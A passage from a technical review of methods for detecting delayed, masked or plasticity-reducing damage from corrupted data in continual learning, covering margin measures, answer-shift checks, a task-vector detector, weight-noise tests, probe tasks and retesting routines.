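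The median true-label rank of 0.65 also needs careful interpretation. A network that has learned only 40 of 100 classes will probably rank the other 60 last, so even a class it has completely forgotten could score about 0.6.

A more basic problem for detecting delayed damage is that the confusion margin and all three rank measures equal 1 whenever the network is right, because p then equals p_max and r equals 1. A clean image of a three classified correctly with a probability of 0.51 gets the same values as one with 0.99. These four measures distinguish between degrees of failure, but right after a corrupted task the network still classifies nearly all the clean images correctly. Confidence, normalised KL and the ordinary margin vary among correct answers, so they are better suited to an early warning.

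#### Does plain loss work as well?

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the measures were useful by using recent trends in them to choose which classes the network should rehearse more often. With trends calculated over three epochs, final accuracy was 41.1% using either log rank or ordinary loss and 34.8% using accuracy, compared with 36.3% when all classes were rehearsed equally. Over ten epochs, loss led to the least forgetting of all the signals. A developer who already records loss separately for each class therefore has most of the benefit of these measures.

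None of these experiments used corrupted data. The images used to calculate margins also matter more than the formula. In the worked example, marked threes had perfect scores, so margins calculated on a corrupted validation set would look excellent.

#### Margins that predict forgetting

Language models provide better evidence that margins can give advance warning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, in nearly 600 pretraining runs, with models of 30 to 600 million weights. Muon gave a lower pretraining loss with any amount of data. But beyond a certain amount, the models trained with AdamW forgot less when they learned new tasks. For fine-tuning on mathematics, this crossover came at 320 tokens per weight in the smallest models and only 10 in the largest.

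Pretraining loss would therefore have led a developer to choose the wrong model. Li and colleagues found that a different quantity, the margin-to-spread ratio, changed in step with the fine-tuning results. It is

ρ = h / κ,

where h is the correct answer's score minus the average wrong answer's, and κ is the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores. Muon's models had the higher ratio with little data and AdamW's with a lot. Because both h and κ grow if a model simply makes all its scores larger, the ratio is easier to compare between models than a raw margin.

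They also prove a guarantee. If random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every score, the expected share of wrong answers that stay below the correct one is at least

ρ² / (ρ² + 1 + 2σ²/κ²).

With noise as large as the spread, the guarantee is 75% for a ratio of 3 and 92% for a ratio of 6. It is weaker than it sounds, because even one wrong answer that overtakes the correct one causes a mistake. The study also compared optimisers rather than clean and corrupted data, so it supports recording margins but does not show that they would reveal corruption.

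### Measure how far an update moves the model

A developer can also save the model before each update and compare its answers with those of the updated version. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p_after(y) ln [p_after(y) / p_before(y)],

where the sum covers all possible answers y. If a model gave two answers probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 before an update and gives them 0.85 and 0.15 afterwards, the divergence is 0.01. If it gives them 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is 0.31. A language model has far too many possible answers to add up, so in practice the developer generates a sample with the updated model and averages the difference in log probability under the two versions. This needs no labels.

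Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights separately on each of 23 equally sized datasets. They measured how much its scores dropped on five tests of science, general knowledge and programming. The more the fine-tuning shifted the model's answers, the more its scores dropped, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between shift and change in score. If the datasets were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about −0.67 to −0.94.

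The datasets differed in many ways besides the shift they caused, so Koh and colleagues ran a second experiment that paired the same mathematics problems with three kinds of solution. Forgetting and the shift were both greatest when the model trained on another model's full reasoning, smaller when it trained on that model's final solutions alone, and smallest when it trained on correct solutions it had written itself.

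Both experiments used one model, one random seed and LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. They also measured shift and forgetting at the same time, so the shift was a sign of forgetting that had already happened.

Checking for large shifts in a network's answers is of limited use against delayed damage. When a network learns altered threes and then fives, its answers for clean threes probably shift most while it learns the fives, at about the time accuracy falls. The check could still help a developer who has unlabelled clean images but no labelled test. It would not work with rehearsed or marked images, because continual-learning methods are designed to keep the answers on those images unchanged. Good data can also cause large shifts, as the reasoning traces did in Koh and colleagues' second experiment.

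#### A detector that can undo an update

Pawlak and colleagues designed a detector to judge whether a whole task is corrupt. It works as follows:

1. Save the network before it learns the new task.
2. After training, run the task's images through the old and new versions and average the activity in each layer.
3. Measure the distance between the two averages layer by layer, and add up the distances from the first layer to the last.
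4. Calculate how steeply this running total rises, expressed as an angle.
5. Compare the angle with those from an early task known to be clean, which the developer has trained several times with different seeds. If the new angle is larger than the chosen threshold, restore the saved network and skip the task.

The paper calls this a task-vector method, although that term normally refers to a difference between two sets of weights. The detector is practical because it needs only one trusted task and no clean copy of the new data. If it works, it also removes the corruption before later tasks can make the damage worse.

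With the threshold at the largest clean angle, it caught 80% of the tasks in which every class was blurred and 60% of those in which half were. How useful that is depends on the number of false alarms. If a share q of all tasks is corrupt, and the detector flags a share d of the corrupt tasks and a share f of the clean ones, the share of alarms that are false is

(1 − q)f / [(1 − q)f + qd].

Pawlak and colleagues state that 8% of their test tasks were corrupt, but the detailed results in their appendix do not fit that share. They report an overall accuracy of 92.3% when every class was blurred and 86.2% when half were. In the half-blurred case, the detector correctly classified 97.8% of clean tasks and 60% of corrupt ones. If 8% of tasks were corrupt, its overall accuracy would be 94.8%, not the reported 86.2%. All the figures fit if there were 45 clean tasks and 20 corrupt ones, which would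 mean the detector raised a false alarm on one clean task in 45, or 2.2%. An 8% share, combined with the reported overall accuracies, would instead mean that about half of the alarms were false when every class was blurred, and about two thirds when half were.

The table applies that correction to three of the five thresholds tested. In the last two columns, the lower figure is for tasks with every class blurred, and the higher figure is for tasks with half the classes blurred.

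| Threshold | False alarms in 45 clean tasks | Caught, all classes blurred | Caught, half blurred | False share of alarms if 8% of tasks are corrupt | False share if 1% are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 1 | 80% | 60% | 24–30% | 73–79% |
| 90th percentile | 1 | 85% | 70% | 23–27% | 72–76% |
| 75th percentile | 9 | 95% | 80% | 71–74% | 95–96% |

One false alarm in 45 clean tasks is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%, in which case more than 60% of alarms would be false even if 8% of tasks were corrupt. The clean tasks also came from repeated splits of the same hundred classes, so they were more alike than tasks from different suppliers would be. Automatically skipping flagged tasks would discard a sound one with every false alarm, so it would be safer to hold the data for inspection.

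The detector has not been tested on a faint mark. A few grey pixels leave the rest of an image unchanged, so they would probably change the average activity much less than blur does and be harder to detect.

### Add noise to the weights

Adding random noise to a copy of the model is a cheap imitation of further learning. Springer and colleagues used this test to show that language models become more sensitive as pretraining continues. They replaced the weights θ with

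θ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ).

Here Σ describes how widely the weights varied at random initialization, and γ sets the strength of the noise. If a layer's weights started with a standard deviation of 0.02 and γ is 0.025, the noise in that layer has a standard deviation of 0.0005. A developer would test several random draws of the noise at a few values of γ and record the loss on clean examples of each class. Each draw requires only one round of testing and no training.

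The worked example with threes suggests that the test could reveal a thin margin. If the noise on each of the two weights has a standard deviation of 0.1, the clean three falls below the threshold in about 14% of draws after training on marked images, but almost never in the control run. A marked three also stays above the threshold in nearly every draw, so this test too needs clean images.

Watts and colleagues give evidence that a language model's response to noise is related to how much it later forgets. Three changes to pretraining each made small models more robust to noise and reduced forgetting after fine-tuning: sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a higher peak learning rate, and a shorter period of lowering the learning rate at the end.

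Storing each weight in 4 bits, a common way to shrink a model, had a similar effect to noise. For models trained on 24 billion tokens, this compression raised the loss by 0.14 after standard pretraining and by 0.08 after SAM. Developers who already compress their models could get a rough version of the test with no extra work.

Robustness did not always carry over to fine-tuning. In the billion-weight model, SAM reduced the loss from compression by 40%. Watts and colleagues found a benefit after fine-tuning on mathematics, but not after fine-tuning on music data. A random-noise test measures average sensitivity over all directions, whereas training moves the weights in a particular one. Suppose a model has 100 directions, and the loss has a curvature of 1 in 99 of them and 100 in the last. The average is about 2, so an update along the last direction would do about 50 times the average harm.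 If learning fives moves the weights in such a direction, the noise test will greatly underestimate the danger to threes.

Sensitivity can also vary during training. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) made a tiny change to the weights at different checkpoints of one run and then continued training. Two hundred steps later, the weight update differed from the undisturbed run's by 96% of its size for a change at step 2,000, and by only 4% for a change at step 4,000. The experiment measured divergence in training rather than a rise in loss, but it is a good reason to compare corrupted and control runs at the same step and to test several neighbouring checkpoints.

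### Train a copy on a probe task

The most direct check is to train a copy of the model on a probe task, which is a fixed extra task, and then test the copy again on all the earlier classes. The developer puts a control copy through the same steps to separate the delayed part of the damage from ordinary forgetting.

The protocol proposed below combines the control runs of Guo and colleagues with recent work on testing checkpoints. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

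1. Collect at least 200 clean test images for every class and do not use them for training.
2. Save a checkpoint before the new task and another right after it.
3. Build the control by returning to the checkpoint before the task and training on hand-checked data for the same classes. If there are few such data, train the suspect version again on an equally small sample, so that both versions have seen the same amount.
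4. Choose two probe tasks whose classes resemble existing ones, and one whose classes do not. For threes, fives and eights would be good choices, with sevens for contrast.
5. Train copies of both versions on each probe task, using the continual-learning method and learning rate planned for later tasks. Use five random seeds, and give both versions the same seeds and order of examples.
6. Test every earlier class at several points during the probe and at the end. Record accuracy, margin and loss, and repeat the test with the probe's classes removed from the possible answers.
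7. For each class, calculate the gap between control and suspect copies at the end of the probe, and subtract the gap that existed before it.
8. Apply a stopping rule set in advance. For example, reject the data if the 95% interval for the delayed part lies entirely above five points in any class, and accept them if it lies entirely below five points in every class. Otherwise run five more seeds. If the result is still unclear, hold the data back. Widen the intervals to allow for the number of classes and for looking twice.

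Running three probe tasks with five seeds each takes 30 short training runs, because each seed needs a suspect copy and a control copy. Five seeds may be too few for some methods. If the delayed part of the damage varied as much as it did over the whole MNIST sequence, estimating it to within three points would take a few seeds with OWM but about 20 with iCaRL.

#### Why the choice of probe matters

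A poorly chosen probe could underestimate the delayed damage. In the digit experiment with the fast gradient sign method, a developer who stopped after fours would have estimated the delayed part at about 5 points, but one who continued through fives would have estimated it at more than 36. Because the network learned fours first, fives alone might have had a somewhat different effect.

A developer could choose probes from the unused classes that the model most often confuses with clean images of the suspect class. Later tasks may still interfere in ways that no probe did, so a good result lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The probe data also need checking, because a fault in them could harm both copies and hide the difference.

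The control is often the hardest part to provide. A developer without enough clean data could compare the suspect class's loss with that of similar classes from trusted tasks. But this comparison cannot distinguish the effect of corruption from natural differences in how easily classes are forgotten.

#### What few-shot tests add

Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) showed in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* that retraining copies of many checkpoints is feasible on small image datasets. They trained networks on sequences of up to 20 tasks. They then trained copies of each checkpoint on 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples of each task and tested them on that task. A 20-task sequence required 2,000 tests (20 checkpoints × 20 tasks × 5 example counts).

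Five examples restored much of the accuracy on tasks that the networks seemed to have forgotten, even after training with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy rose far more on these tasks than on tasks the networks had never learned, so some of the old knowledge must have survived. After a probe task has exposed damage, a developer could likewise train the network on a few clean threes. A quick recovery would suggest that the network had kept most of what it knew about threes. This check has to come after the retest in step 6, because the clean examples would repair the damage that the retest is meant to detect.

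The study also found a loss of plasticity that did not show up in the usual measure, accuracy right after full training on each task, which was nearly the same for all the methods. Over long sequences of tasks, networks trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) became steadily worse at learning future tasks from only ten examples.

Inamdar and colleagues measure the speed of learning by plotting error against the number of examples, rescaling the curve so that its highest error is 1 and its lowest is 0, and taking its average height. A higher average means slower learning. A network whose error is 0.8 with no examples and 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 after 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples has an average of 0.23. If the errors were 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the average would be 0.51. Rescaling hides the size of the improvement. A network whose error fell only from 0.80 to 0.79 could also score 0.23,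 so a developer should report the final error as well.

The probe runs provide these data with little extra work. If the suspect copy learns the probe task more slowly or less well than the control copy when both can choose only among the probe's classes, corruption has probably reduced its plasticity. Inamdar and colleagues did not use corrupted data, but the earlier study of reinforcement-learning agents with noisy observations used a similar test and found that plasticity fell during training.

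### Keep retesting, and keep the records

No early check is certain to find the damage, so a developer also needs to test old tasks for as long as training continues. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) describes a simple routine for three tasks. The researchers test the base model and every later checkpoint on all three, including those the model has not yet learned, for 12 tests in total. The gain from training on a task is the change in accuracy from just before the model learns it to just after. An unusually small gain could be an early sign of reduced plasticity.

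The number of tests grows quickly as a model learns more tasks. Testing every task learned so far, including the newest, after each of 100 tasks takes 5,050 tests. Ruiz and colleagues found a pattern that could reduce the number of test conditions. In two of their four sets of robot tasks, the model tended to fail on the same combinations of task and checkpoint whether they changed the camera, the lighting or something else. The average correlation between results under any two kinds of change was 0.73 in one set and 0.82 in the other, so for simple tasks, one or two altered versions of the old tests might reveal most of what all seven would. In the two harder sets, success had fallen too close to zero for any such pattern to be visible.

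#### Tracing a late failure to its data

When a retest finds a failure, the developer has to trace it to the data that caused it. That requires a record, for every checkpoint, of which files the model trained on, where they came from, and how the team processed them. The record also needs to include the contents of any replay memory, since a faulty image can remain there for many tasks.

The search should begin with the task that originally taught the failing class, because looking for the checkpoint where accuracy fell would lead only to the later task that exposed the damage, such as the fives. The developer returns to the checkpoint before the original task, replaces the suspect data with clean data, and repeats the later tasks unchanged. If most of the failure disappears, the original data were at fault.

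If the data came from many sources, the developer can search for a faulty one by replacing half of the remaining suspects in each round. With 64 sources and a single faulty one, six rounds would find it. Each round repeats all the later training, which takes a lot of compute for large models. The method also works less well if several sources share a fault, because both halves may then contain faulty sources. With heavy corruption, the failing class may not be the corrupted one, since blur in one task can harm others.

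Repeated runs will differ even if the data stay the same, so a developer should do several runs with each version of the data before blaming a source for the difference. Checkpoints should include the optimiser's state as well as the weights, because in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, small changes to the optimiser's stored averages had effects comparable to changes in the weights.

### Matching the checks to the damage

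In the table, "tested" means researchers have tried the check with corrupted data or noisy observations. "Inferred" means support for the check comes from theory or from experiments with clean data.

| Check | Delayed damage | Masked damage | Plasticity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with another data source | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred; can reveal the cause but not the loss |
| Clean test right after the task | Tested; shows the early gap but not its growth | Tested | Does not measure it |
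| Margins and loss on clean data | Inferred | Inferred | Does not measure it |
| Shift in the model's answers | Inferred; the warning may come late | Does not measure it | Does not measure it |
| Task-vector detector | Inferred | Tested with blur | Inferred; undoing the update should prevent the loss |
| Noise in the weights | Inferred | Adds little to a clean test | Does not measure it |
| Probe task on a copy | Inferred | Inferred; depends on its clean tests | Tested in reinforcement learning |
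| Repeated tests of old tasks | Tested; shows the damage once it has begun | Tested, if the test data are clean | Inferred from smaller gains on new tasks |
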